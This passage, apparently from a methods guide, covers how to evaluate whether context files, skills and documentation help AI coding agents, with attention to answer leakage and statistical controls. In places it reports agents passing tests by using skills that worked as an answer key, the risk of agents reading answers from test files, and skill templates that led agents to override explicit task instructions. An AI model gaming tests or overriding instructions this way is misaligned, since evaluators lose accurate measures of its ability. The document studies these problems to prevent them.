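Skills did harm on 13 of the 87 tasks, and Li and colleagues compared successful and failed runs to find out how. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have been enough. For a task on adaptive cruise control, the skill recommended an elaborate optimization method, and the pass rate fell by 5.6 points. Other skills replaced an approach that the agent would have carried out well, or required a tool that the agent could not debug. A long skill has more room for such prescriptions and takes up more of the model's context. Li and colleagues report a setup that keeps only the latest 8,000 tokens of a session, where a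 long document could displace the agent's recent work or soon be dropped itself.

The numbers on length are weaker evidence than they look because they compare different tasks rather than short and long versions of the same skill. A complicated task may need both a longer skill and more ability. Only five tasks had skills in the longest category. A better experiment would shorten the skills for a fixed set of tasks and measure the pass rate again.

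When a task involves several skills, the instructions for combining them also matter. Cheng and colleagues varied only these instructions, keeping the skills the same, on 41 tasks with at least three skills each. A plan with a goal for each stage worked better than just listing the order in which to use the skills. On tasks with five or six skills, also stating which intermediate result each step needs added 3 to 12 points, depending on the agent. Part of the problem with large bundles of skills may therefore be a lack of organization.

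### Skills that agents wrote themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether three agents could write their own skills instead of relying on experts, and all three scored lower with these skills than with none. In one session, the agent read a task and wrote a reusable procedure for tasks of that kind, under instructions not to solve it. In a new session, the agent attempted the task with only those skills. The pass rate fell from 43.0% without skills to 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, from 46.8% to 35.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and from 36.0% to 24.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Skills written by people had raised the scores without skills by 18 to 25 points.

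Some of the written skills contained errors stated as fact. For a task about a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill that the measurements were in millimeters and included a script to convert them. In both runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent in the next session used the script without checking it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The human-written skill includes a warning against this assumption. In the clearest success, the skill listed the components that the tests would check, so it worked as an answer key.

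Bad content in the skills cannot explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues examined twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and ten contain no sign that the agent noticed the new skills. An unread skill should not change the score. Missing runs could account for one to three points of the drop. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort the agent needed for the task. This two-session procedure did worse than no skills at all, but that is weak evidence that models cannot write a useful skill.

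### Testing public skills one at a time

SkillsBench starts from tasks and tests whether suitable skills help, while Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started from existing skills and tested whether each one served its purpose. They chose 98 public software engineering skills and matched each with a real repository. For every skill, a language model wrote tests and ten requirements, each meant to exercise a different part of the skill. Four combinations of model and harness then attempted each requirement once with the skill and once without. The harness loaded the skill by command, so the agent could not overlook it.

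Han and colleagues found that adding a skill raised the average share of tests passed from 76.6% to 76.9%. Of the 98 skills, 92 had no statistically significant effect, four helped, and two did harm.

The most helpful skill concerns Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. The skill raised the share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents were expected to use Viper under the requirements, but in half of the runs without the skill, they never added it and wrote their own code instead. The skill on asynchronous programming in Python lowered the share by 17 percentage points. Its templates led agents to override explicit instructions in the task, for example by putting required files in a different place.

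Testing 98 skills for significance would be expected to flag up to five by chance, so some of the six exceptions may not be real. The Viper result is more convincing because the skill helped all four agents and improved results on nine of ten requirements. Ten requirements are also too few to detect a small effect, so a skill with no significant effect may still have a small one. But the overall average is based on 3,920 pairs of runs, and in 69% of them the agent got exactly the same test result with and without the skill. In some of these identical pairs the agent passed every test even without the skill, but in slightly more than half, both runs failed at least one test, so the skill had room to help.

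### Why the results conflict

The way SkillsBench selected its tasks probably accounts for part of the difference. Its guidelines require tasks to be significantly easier with skills, so reviewers ran each proposed task with and without skills and rejected those with no measurable difference. Li and colleagues explain that such tasks reveal little about how well skills work. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark that compares how well agents use skills, but it makes the average gain a poor estimate of what a developer can expect from adding a skill to an arbitrary task. If the reviewers had dropped 87 otherwise suitable tasks on which skills made no difference, including them would have halved the average gain from 16.6 to 8.3 points. The number actually dropped for this reason is unclear, because the reviewers also rejected tasks for other reasons, such as artificial data.

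Selection alone cannot explain the gain, because lucky results in the reviewers' trials could not produce an improvement in all 18 combinations or raise tasks from almost no successes to more than half. But the 16.6-point gain applies to tasks where someone had already seen a skill make a difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale that Li and colleagues devised, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

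The AGENTS.md study may be biased in the opposite direction. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the description of each of the 138 tasks, because small projects often describe changes too vaguely for a fair test. Some descriptions were empty. The new descriptions state the expected behavior and, for new features, the exact inputs, outputs and error messages. Agents therefore get the specification in both conditions, but the model had seen the real fix when it rewrote the descriptions and may have included facts that an agent would otherwise have needed from the context file.

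Gloaguen and colleagues partly tested this explanation by rewriting the descriptions in SWE-bench Lite in the same way and repeating the comparison with generated context files. Without a context file, the more precise descriptions raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 57.0% to 70.8%. Adding a context file changed GPT-5.2's score by −2 points and Qwen3-30B's by +2 with the original descriptions, and by −4 and −2 with the rewritten ones. Context files therefore looked slightly worse after the rewriting, as expected if the explanation is right, but the shifts amount to 6 and 12 tasks out of 300 in single runs. Since the files did not help much with the original descriptions either, the rewriting cannot be the main reason for the result on SWE-bench. The experiment cannot show whether rewriting hid a benefit of the developers' files, because SWE-bench has no such files to test.

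SWE-Skills-Bench also has precise descriptions. Each requirement lists the files the agent may need to change and the criteria for success, so an agent without the skill already has information about much of what the tests will check.

The type of knowledge probably matters more than the wording of the tasks. An overview of a repository repeats what an agent can read in the code, and many public skills for software engineering describe practices that models learned in training. But the flood skill names a method that most agents did not choose without it. Within SkillsBench, software engineering gained less than half as much as natural science, although the same selection rule applied to both.

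A pass rate can also miss the purpose of a context file. If a file tells agents to use a particular package manager, an agent that obeys satisfies the developers without passing any more tests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) score task completion and compliance with instructions separately. They work at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. In one task, an agent must repair a script that uses an outdated command-line tool. One set of criteria covers whether the repaired script does its job, for example by downloading the right model. Another covers whether the script follows the skill's conventions, such as checking the user's identity with exactly `hf auth whoami`. On the second kind of criterion, the best agents scored about 88 out of 100 with access to the skill, and several cheaper ones scored between 57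 and 60.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues derived the tasks and criteria from the skills and used a language model as the judge, so an agent without the skill would lose points for not following rules it had never seen. A high score for following conventions therefore does not show that the skill makes the code better. Adherence to conventions may still be the right thing to measure for a company that wants uniform code.

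### What to put in the file and what to leave out

A context file should contain instructions that an agent needs and cannot find in the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting it to matters such as unusual conventions, and leaving out anything that is already in the README. They advise against generated files for now, although their own experiment suggests an exception for repositories with hardly any documentation. For the chart repository, a useful file could be this short:

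```
Use seaborn 0.13.0. Treat deprecated parameters as errors.
Take chart colors from plots/palette.py. Do not define new ones.
After a change, run only the tests for that module.
The full test suite takes 20 minutes. Run it once, at the end.
If the task asks for something different, follow the task.
```

The file has no list of folders, because overviews did not help agents find the right code. It also has no general advice to test thoroughly. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in its pass rate. A warning about slow tests is worth including because it tells the agent something specific that would take a lot of work to discover. The last line is there to prevent the problem with the asynchronous programming skill, whose templates overrode the task.

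A skill can go into more detail because the agent loads it only for suitable tasks. The most successful skills in SkillsBench included a working script with sensible defaults, identified the right data source and described its quirks, or stated a rule the result must obey. Their descriptions were specific enough for an agent to recognize at once when to use them. Li and colleagues also recommend stating when a procedure does not apply and giving a simpler alternative. Cheng and colleagues add steps for recovering from errors and a check of the finished result.

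A skill needs to do more than match the subject of the task. On 23 tasks, Cheng and colleagues compared skills that a search had ranked by relevance, and in 23% of the comparisons a lower-ranked skill outperformed the top-ranked one. Choosing skills that covered the operations each task required raised the pass rate by 4 to 6 points, which is only about one task out of 23.

An evaluator has to be stricter than a developer about what goes into the context file. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to include the exact format that the tests inspect, which is sensible for getting the work done. But in a test of domain knowledge, the format is a specification and belongs in the task statement. To test how an agent performs in use, the evaluator should supply the context file the developers have, even if a better one would be easy to write.

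## Keeping the answer out of the supplied material

Documentation, notes and skills should give a model the information it needs and leave the programming to the model. If they also contain the solution, or something close enough to copy, the model can pass the test without doing the programming. This leakage makes domain knowledge look more useful than it is. It often happens by accident, because documentation contains examples, which are a convenient source of test tasks.

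### From general principle to solution

A transposed convolution, an operation in machine learning, stretches a sequence of numbers. Its stride determines how much longer the result is, and its padding determines whether extra values at the ends stay in. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes a task that uses this operation in Ivy, a Python library. The prompt gives the model the inputs `x` and `filters` and the expected output, and the model must write one line of code. The table shows what an evaluator could add to the prompt, from least to most revealing. The near-identical example is invented, and the signature and usage example are shortened.

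| Material | Text in the prompt | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | "The stride sets the length of the output. The padding decides whether extra values at the ends stay in." | Find the function, the order of its inputs and both settings |
| API signature | `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, strides, padding)`, where padding is `'SAME'` or `'VALID'` | Work out both settings from the expected output |
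| Usage example | `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 1, 'VALID')` | Notice that this task needs other settings, and work them out |
| Near-identical example | `ivy.conv1d_transpose(a, kernel, 2, 'SAME')` | Rename two variables |
| Solution | `y = ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 2, 'SAME')` | Copy the line |

The last two rows are leakage. The usage example is harmless here, but it would be the solution to a task that needed a stride of 1 and `'VALID'`. An evaluator therefore has to compare each documentation page with every task it accompanies, rather than approve it once for all of them.

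### A study in which the documentation contained the answer

Chen and colleagues collected documentation for 1,017 functions in Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy, four Python libraries that relatively few people use. Each page had a description, a list of parameters and a code example. To make a task, they ran an example, recorded its output and removed the line that called the function. The model had to write the missing line, and it passed if its code produced the same output.

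The four main models tested were all small or medium-sized and are now old. In the most realistic condition, a search program chose five pages for the prompt. This raised the average pass rate by 83% to 220% in relative terms, depending on the library. On Polars, for example, it rose from 18.48% to 59.09%.

The examples seemed to be the most useful part of the documentation. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest of the four models, fell from 66–82% to 22–39% across the libraries. Removing the descriptions changed little, and removing the parameter lists helped slightly.

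Each documentation page contained the example from which the task was taken, so a model could find the task's opening lines there and copy the line that followed. Chen and colleagues say they did this to explore the upper limit of what documentation can achieve. When they removed the examples, they therefore removed the answers as well.

The overlap also helped the search program, which ranked pages by the words they shared with the task, because the task's opening lines were on the right page. The program placed that page in the top five for 72–94% of tasks. Without the examples, none of the study's three search methods did so for more than 33%. Part of Qwen's drop therefore came from worse searches. When the researchers supplied the right page directly, removing the example lowered Qwen's score much less, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

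A side experiment has the same problem. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the Polars examples into requests in ordinary English, and the models wrote whole programs from those requests. Documentation with the examples raised the average pass rate from 21.44% to 42.73%. Without the examples, it raised the rate only to 27.65%, even though the search found the right page slightly more often. About 15 of the 21 percentage points gained therefore depended on the examples. Some of that gain may come from models learning from the examples rather than copying them, but the experiment can't separate the two.

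### What changed with a different example

The documentation gave more than one example for each of 133 Ivy functions. Chen and colleagues used one for the task and put another, with a different output, on the page. They supplied the right page directly and added a fifth model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers.

| Model | No documentation | Page with a different example | Page without an example | Different example only |
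|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Documentation still helped every model, by 22 to 35 points, so the main result was not just due to copying. But all four main models did better with the example deleted. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved only one more task, while DeepSeek-Coder solved 14 more and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 16 more. The reasoning model solved two fewer tasks without the example, which is too few to mean much.

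The models often copied details that didn't fit the new task. In the transposed convolution task, the example on the page used `'VALID'`, and so did Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, although the task needed `'SAME'`. It solved the task after Chen and colleagues added four more examples, two with each setting. Anyone repeating this should check that none of the new examples combines `'SAME'` with a stride of 2, because that would be the near-identical example from the table above.

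The study is therefore evidence that documentation helps with less common libraries. It doesn't show that ordinary documentation would produce gains of 83% to 220%, because ordinary documentation rarely contains the user's exact problem.

On Ivy, all five models did better with a page without an example than with an example alone, so the claim that examples matter most also fails, at least for this library. Ivy may be unusual, because its functions resemble those of popular libraries such as PyTorch and models can guess how to use them. In the main experiments, removing the examples lowered performance less on Ivy than on the other libraries.

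The study's finding that models can tolerate mistakes in a parameter list also needs a new test, because in those experiments the correct call appeared on the same page as the mistake.

### How to audit the material

An evaluator can check for leakage in four steps:

1. Write the material independently of the tasks. The writer should not see the task statements, the reference solutions or the tests. Existing documentation is fine as long as the tasks don't come from its examples.
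2. Search the material for names, constants, file paths and outputs that belong to a particular task, and for commands from its reference solution. A person should read each match, because a common function name proves nothing.
3. Replace each example with one that needs different settings and gives a different output, then run the test again. Run it once more with no examples. A large drop after the replacement suggests copying, but a different example can also mislead a model, and the run without examples helps to tell these apart.
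4. Test the same material on tasks for which nobody wrote it.

Software can do much of the searching for leaked answers. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a skill and another checks it. The checker flags any text of four or more characters that matches a file name, field name or value from the practice task. It also flags scripts of more than 200 lines, because a script that long is almost always a complete solution.

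If an agent can search a repository, the audit has to cover everything the agent could find there. *SpecAgent* (2025) describes this problem in code completion. The model has to write a function that the benchmark removed from a finished project, but other files still call that function, and the project may contain the tests that determine the score. The evaluator should use the project as it was before the function existed. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) reports checking its queries for the exact path of the right file, the text of the fix and the identifier of the change that introduced it, and finding none of them. It claims only to have excluded these direct forms of leakage.

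The fourth step can reveal problems that a text search would miss. In *SkillEvolver*, the agent writes its skill while practicing on a variant of the task with different data and file names. For one task, it practiced on a medical intake form and learned to leave a box empty if the description didn't mention its subject. The real task was a small claims court form, which requires some of those boxes to be marked "no". The agent had passed all four attempts without a skill and failed all five with it. The rule contained no names or numbers from the practice form, but it still applied only to forms of that kind.

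### How SkillsBench checks for leakage

Li and colleagues built several of these steps into SkillsBench. Contributors had to take skills from public repositories or their own earlier experience instead of writing them for the benchmark. The rules forbid task-specific file names, constants and identifiers, as well as expected outputs, references to particular tests and exact commands that solve a task.

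Every submission then went through four automated checks. Three confirmed that the required files were present, that the reference solution passed the tests and that a person had written the instructions. In the fourth, an AI agent looked for parts of the solution in the skill. A maintainer then spent at least half an hour on each remaining task, considering among other things whether the skill would be useful outside the benchmark and whether an agent could cheat, for example by reading answers from the test files. Of 400 submissions, 87 were accepted, but many of the possible reasons for rejection were unrelated to leakage.

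Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the instructions, skills, reference solutions and tests, and found three tasks that these checks had missed. In each, the tests enforce a rule that appears in the skill but not in the instructions.

One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate, and the answer must be within 0.01 km of the reference. The reference distance, 3,878 km, comes from a flat map projection named only in the skill. The usual formula for distances on a globe gives 3,553 km, which fails. Li and colleagues described an agent that used this formula, got 3,562 km and failed. The missing projection is a more likely explanation for most of the error than the wrong plate boundary coordinate they blamed.

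In another task, the agent has to write formulas into a spreadsheet. The tests read only the formulas' stored results, and some Python tools save a formula without calculating it. The skill tells the agent to recalculate before saving. Zhang and Long ran the tests on two spreadsheets with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the other passed three.

The remaining case is the flood task from the previous section. Li and colleagues attribute its large gain to a statistical method named in the skill. According to Zhang and Long, the instructions don't define a flood, but the skill gives the source of the water-level thresholds and a rule for counting flood days. The gain is therefore weaker evidence about scientific knowledge than it first appeared.

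All three are missing specifications rather than leaked solutions. A search for names and numbers from the instructions can't find the map projection, because the instructions never mention it. An evaluator should list everything the tests require and check that the task statement includes it. Running the tests on sample answers also helps. Zhang and Long suspected that a fourth task had the same spreadsheet problem until they found that its tests recalculate the formulas first.

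In the runs Zhang and Long analyzed, skills added an average of 74.6 points on these three tasks. Excluding the three tasks lowered the benchmark's average gain from 18.7 to 16.1 points. They didn't run agents with corrected instructions, so it is unknown how much of the 74.6 points came from the hidden rules. The skills also contain useful advice, and recalculating a spreadsheet before sending it to someone is good practice anyway.

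Testing on new tasks won't expose an unstated rule if the new tasks have the same kind of tests. The practice variants in *SkillEvolver* keep the format of the original tests, and the agent that writes the skill may read the practice tests when its trial runs don't settle a question. It could learn an unstated rule from them and put it in the skill, and the resulting gain on the real task would look like expertise that carries over to new data.

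### When the background is most of the solution

The text that an expert would consult sometimes contains most of the solution. Several of SciCode's background notes derive a formula, so the model only has to program it and no longer has to show that it can do the derivation. This is true even though such a note is not an answer key in the usual sense, since the same derivation could appear in a textbook.

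Programming contests show the same problem more clearly. Organizers often publish an editorial after a contest, explaining the algorithm for each problem and why it works. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 83 contest problems with and without these editorials. The editorials raised the average pass@1 from 23.2% to 37.7%, and GPT-5's from 67.5% to 83.1%. When the models wrote their own editorials first, the average was 23.1%, so the gain came from the experts' ideas rather than from having a plan in the prompt.

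The models failed most of the problems even when given the algorithm, so writing the program is a real test in itself. But it is a different test from solving the whole problem, and models can rank differently on it. OpenAI's o3 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 51.8% to 43.4% without editorials, but Gemini led by 72.3% to 63.9% with them. Hadhoud and colleagues use the editorials to separate the ability to find an algorithm from the ability to program it. A failure without the editorial could come from either, while a failure with it points to the programming.

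Whether a derivation counts as leakage depends on what the evaluator is claiming about the model, as it does with the name of a seaborn parameter. The derivation belongs in the prompt if the claim is that the model can turn a handbook formula into working code, but not if the claim is that it can solve scientific problems.

One way to check whether a note gives away the answer is to show it to a competent programmer who doesn't know the field. If that person can write the function by following the note line by line, the augmented condition mostly tests programming.

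As with other background notes, the evaluator can add the derivation to the prompt in parts. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks with no background, 30% with the starting equations and 80% with the final formulas. Most of its difficulty is in deriving the formulas from the equations, and reporting only the 80% score would hide this.

The evaluator can also supply the derivation for a related case, such as two interacting particles when the task has three. The model then has to understand the method well enough to extend it, much as it has to adapt a usage example with different settings. If the evaluator supplies the full derivation, the result should be reported as "wrote correct code from a supplied derivation" rather than "solved the physics problem".

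## Measuring the gain with proper controls

Even when the supplied material contains no answers, the difference between two pass rates can mislead. A longer prompt can change a score whatever the extra text is about. So can chance, because models often answer the same prompt differently. An evaluator can separate these influences from the effect of the domain knowledge in six steps:

1. Fix the model version, harness, tasks, tests and settings, and save everything the model reads.
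2. Run every task in both the bare and the augmented condition.
3. Add a length-matched control, in which irrelevant text of the same length replaces the domain knowledge.
4. Repeat all three conditions several times.
5. Count the tasks that the added knowledge won and lost, and calculate the gain with its margin of error.
6. Report what the added text cost.

Saving the full prompts matters because the bare condition may contain more than the evaluator intended. The SkillsBench maintainers checked the opening prompts of 190 runs in the OpenHands harness. According to Zhang and Long, most of these prompts listed 48 skills built into OpenHands, including four of the six prompts from runs that were supposed to have no skills. Alternating between conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the next, also helps keep a temporary server problem from affecting only one of them.

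Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choices most predictable. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, ran 2,520 combinations of task, model and condition three times each, mostly at temperature zero. In 6.6% of them, the three runs did not all have the same result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can make the average score less precise.

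More runs are a better remedy. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each further run helps less, because only adding tasks can correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

Evaluations should report the cost along with the gain. Huang's skills made the input about 4.5 times as long without raising the pass rate. When the pass rate rises, the most useful figure is the cost of each additional solution. Suppose a model solves 100 tasks for $20 in the bare condition and 112 tasks for $30 with documentation. The average cost per solved task rises only from 20 to 27 cents, but each of the 12 additional solutions costs 83 cents.

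### Three ways to state the gain

If b is the bare pass rate and a the augmented pass rate, then

gain = a − b
relative gain = (a − b) / b
normalized gain = (a − b) / (1 − b)

The relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score. The normalized gain is the improvement divided by the share of tasks the model failed in the bare condition. Li and colleagues use the normalized gain in SkillsBench and credit it to Richard Hake's 1998 study of physics courses.

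Where documentation helped most can depend on which of the three measures is used. The table uses Chen and colleagues' averages for four models with retrieved documentation. The documentation they used contained the answers to the tasks, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about ordinary documentation. The gains are calculated from the unrounded pass rates.

| Library | Bare | Augmented | Gain | Relative gain | Normalized gain |
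|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 19.3% | 57.1% | 37.7 points | 195% | 0.47 |
| Pandas | 56.3% | 80.0% | 23.8 points | 42% | 0.54 |

Ibis has the larger gain in points and the larger relative gain, but Pandas has the larger normalized gain. The models failed about 81% of the Ibis tasks in the bare condition, and documentation removed a little under half of those failures. They failed 44% of the Pandas tasks, and documentation removed more than half.

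The relative gain is very large when the bare score is close to zero. On Ibis, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose from 4.85% to 44.85%, a relative gain of 825%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained more points, rising from 23.03% to 66.97%, but its relative gain was only 191%. The normalized gain exaggerates losses when the bare score is high. A fall from 95% to 90% gives a normalized gain of −1, while a fall from 20% to 15% gives −0.06.

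A report should therefore state both pass rates and the gain in points. Readers can then calculate the other two measures themselves.

### Counting tasks won and lost

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once in each condition, with these results:

| | Passes with documentation | Fails with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes bare | 92 | 8 |
| Fails bare | 20 | 80 |

The model solves 100 tasks in the bare condition and 112 with documentation, so the gain is 6 points. The benchmark's 200 tasks are only a sample of the tasks someone could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different gain. The standard error (SE) estimates how large that variation typically is. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain. If the evaluator treats the two pass rates as if they came from different sets of tasks, the calculation is

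SE = √(b(1 − b)/n + a(1 − a)/n)
= √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.56 × 0.44/200) ≈ 0.050

where n is the number of tasks. The interval runs from −3.8 to 15.8 points, so documentation might have done nothing or even some harm.

This calculation ignores the fact that both conditions used the same tasks. A paired analysis gives each task a score of +1 if documentation won it, −1 if documentation lost it and 0 if nothing changed. With W tasks won and L tasks lost,

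SE = √(((W + L)/n − gain²) / n)
= √((28/200 − 0.06²) / 200) ≈ 0.026

The interval now runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points and no longer includes zero. It is narrower because comparing each task with itself cancels the differences in difficulty that tasks show in both conditions. Miller calls this a free reduction in noise and recommends paired analysis wherever practical.

McNemar's test uses only the 28 tasks whose result changed. If documentation made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be a win or a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would then be about 3.6%, a little below the usual threshold of 5%.

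The same gain can be much weaker evidence if more tasks change outcome. With 50 wins and 38 losses, the gain is still 6 points, but the interval runs from −3.2 to 15.2, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time. The evaluator would also want to know why 38 tasks failed only when the documentation was included. Readers can't work out the number of wins and losses from the two pass rates alone.

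The same reasoning shows how many tasks a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% threshold, the evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (share of tasks that change − gain²) / gain²

If 14% of tasks change, detecting a 6-point gain takes about 300 tasks, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,200. The 200 tasks in the example were therefore too few to detect a 6-point gain reliably, even though the result was significant.

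When there are several runs, the evaluator should average each task's results within each condition, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from these per-task differences. Counting three runs of 200 tasks as 600 separate tasks would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Related tasks cause the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for these groups tripled the standard error. Tasks in code benchmarks may similarly share a repository or a library. The solution is to treat each group as a unit, for example by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random and recalculating the gain. The Python library *evalci* does this automatically (*evalci*, 2026).

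### Adding a length-matched control

The control divides the gain into two parts:

gain = (control − bare) + (augmented − control)

The gain combines a length effect, which is the change from a longer prompt alone, and a content effect, which is what the domain knowledge adds beyond that.

Huang used such a control to test four skills for data work like cleaning tables and writing database queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the skills, and nobody edited them. Huang paired each one with an irrelevant skill about setting up office supplies, in the same format and within 1% of its length. Over 56 tasks and nine model setups, the pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 66.9% with the office skills and 67.5% with the data skills. The length effect was therefore −1.4 points and the content effect was +0.6 points, and both intervals include zero.

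The control showed that prompt length had only a small effect, so it is unlikely that the skills contained useful advice whose benefit the longer prompt canceled out. But without any skill, the models solved 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and another 11 less than 30% of the time, so most tasks left little room for a skill to show an effect. The study can rule out a large average benefit but not one of 1 to 3 points.

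No irrelevant text is completely neutral. Huang chose coherent instructions over random characters because gibberish might distract a model. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cautions that padding a prompt to equalize length also adds content that could change what an agent does. The "length effect" therefore includes any confusion that the irrelevant instructions cause. An evaluator can estimate this confusion by comparing scores across two or three unrelated texts.

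A stricter control uses general advice instead of irrelevant text. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) examines a coding skill based on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that one should test a claim by trying to refute it. One control is a skill of equal length that describes ordinary good programming practice. Another reverses Popper's advice and tells the model to look for confirmation. If the Popper skill did no better than the ordinary advice, its Popperian content would not be worth including, even if the skill did better than irrelevant text.

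Agents that choose which skills to open would probably leave an irrelevant one unopened, so the evaluator has to put both the real and the irrelevant text directly into the prompt.

### WebDev-Skills-Bench

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public skills for web development. Their benchmark, WebDev-Skills-Bench, uses 50 existing projects of 20 tasks each, in which later tasks build on earlier ones. They judged every combination of skill and project and kept the 117 pairs in which the skill covers the project's main technology. They ran each of four models without a skill, with the matching skill, and with an unrelated skill whose length was within 5% of the matching one, three times per condition.

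A model that fails a task gets a second attempt, and a second failure ends the project. Pass@2 is the share of tasks the model solves within two attempts. The table gives effects in percentage points.

| Model | Total change in Pass@2 | Length effect | Content effect | Pairs that improved | Added token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 | 30% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 35% | 74% |
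| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 | 17% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 36% | 394% |

The matching skills lowered the average score of every model, and only GPT-5.1's interval for the total change includes zero. DeepSeek's token use rose so much partly because its runs without a skill often failed early and used few tokens.

Yang and Fan conclude that the skills did harm in two ways. For Sonnet 4 and Qwen, adding an unrelated skill was enough to cause most or all of the loss, so a shorter skill might help. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, length made almost no difference, so someone should review what the skills recommend. The evidence for the length effect is fairly good, since the intervals for Sonnet 4 and Qwen exclude zero. The evidence about content is weaker, because GPT-5.1's content effect of −1.1 is nearly the same as Sonnet 4's −0.9, which is not statistically significant.

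The losses were clearest on easy tasks, where Pass@2 fell by 4.0 to 10.7 points across models. On harder tasks the results were too noisy to show a consistent loss, and DeepSeek gained 11.7 points on moderately difficult ones. Yang and Fan suggest that skills make models less flexible on the second attempt. In one project, a test searched the page for the words "Create Blog" and failed because both a heading and a button contained them. Without a skill, Sonnet 4 renamed the button "Submit" and passed. With a skill that recommended naming buttons after what they do, it chose "Create Blog Post", which still contained the words, and the project ended at task 4. A user might well prefer "Create Blog Post" to "Submit", so some of the measured harm may come from how the tests locate page elements.

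A skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. Across the 117 pairs, the correlations between models ranged from −0.08 to +0.12. In the most extreme case, a database skill raised Sonnet 4's Pass@2 on one project from 33% to 67% and lowered DeepSeek's from 42% to 20%.

Yang and Fan recommend testing each skill separately on every model. This is sensible, but noise could explain much of the disagreement between models. Sonnet 4's overall score without a skill varied by 4.4 points between runs, and results for single projects must vary more. Noisy estimates correlate weakly even when the true effects agree. Correlating the gains from one run with those from another run of the same model would help check this. If that correlation were also close to zero, the low correlations between models would be little evidence that skills affect them differently.

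To find out which parts of a skill help, Yang and Fan took five pairs in which the skill had raised scores and removed one part at a time. On average, warnings about what not to do added 3.1 points, recommendations about what to do added nothing, and example code lowered scores by 0.7 points. The effect of example code varied widely between models. It added 8.3 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for Qwen but lowered Sonnet 4's score by 15.3.

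The result for warnings shows the danger of treating related tasks as independent. Yang and Fan compared individual tasks and counted 111 wins and 74 losses for skills with the warnings, a highly significant difference by McNemar's test (p = 0.008). But one early failure can end a project and lose many tasks at once. When they treated each combination of model and project as a unit, the interval ran from −3.3 to 9.8 points, which includes zero.

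The choice of pairs also makes every part more likely to look helpful. Yang and Fan picked the five pairs because the full skills had scored well, and reused those scores in the comparison. Some of the high scores were probably luck, so removing even a useless part would tend to look harmful. Running the full skills again would have avoided this.

The four models are now old, and the benchmark covers only web development. All runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and this may have made second attempts less varied than in ordinary use. The skills were also in the prompt for every task, while many agents load a skill only when it seems relevant. The average losses may therefore not apply to current agents. Still, only the control showed that an unrelated text would cause most of the same loss in Sonnet 4.

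### Signs that a reported gain is unsafe

Most published gains were measured without a length-matched control. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the longer context could explain some of the improvement in SkillsBench, and they call for such controls in future work. Without the control, a study can also underestimate the effect of the added content. For Qwen in WebDev-Skills-Bench, the longer prompt hid a small positive content effect.

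A gain on a single task is also unreliable if it rests on one run, or even three. Zhang and Long reanalyzed 1,421 combinations of task and model setup from SkillsBench, with at most three runs per condition. Scores were lower with skills in 169 of them. If skills had no effect, chance would have produced about 328 losses. No task's average loss was statistically significant, so the apparent harm on 13 tasks in the original study may have been due to chance.

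Some of the losses were probably real, however. Zhang and Long selected combinations in which skills had lowered the score, then checked those combinations in runs they had not used for the selection. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9.

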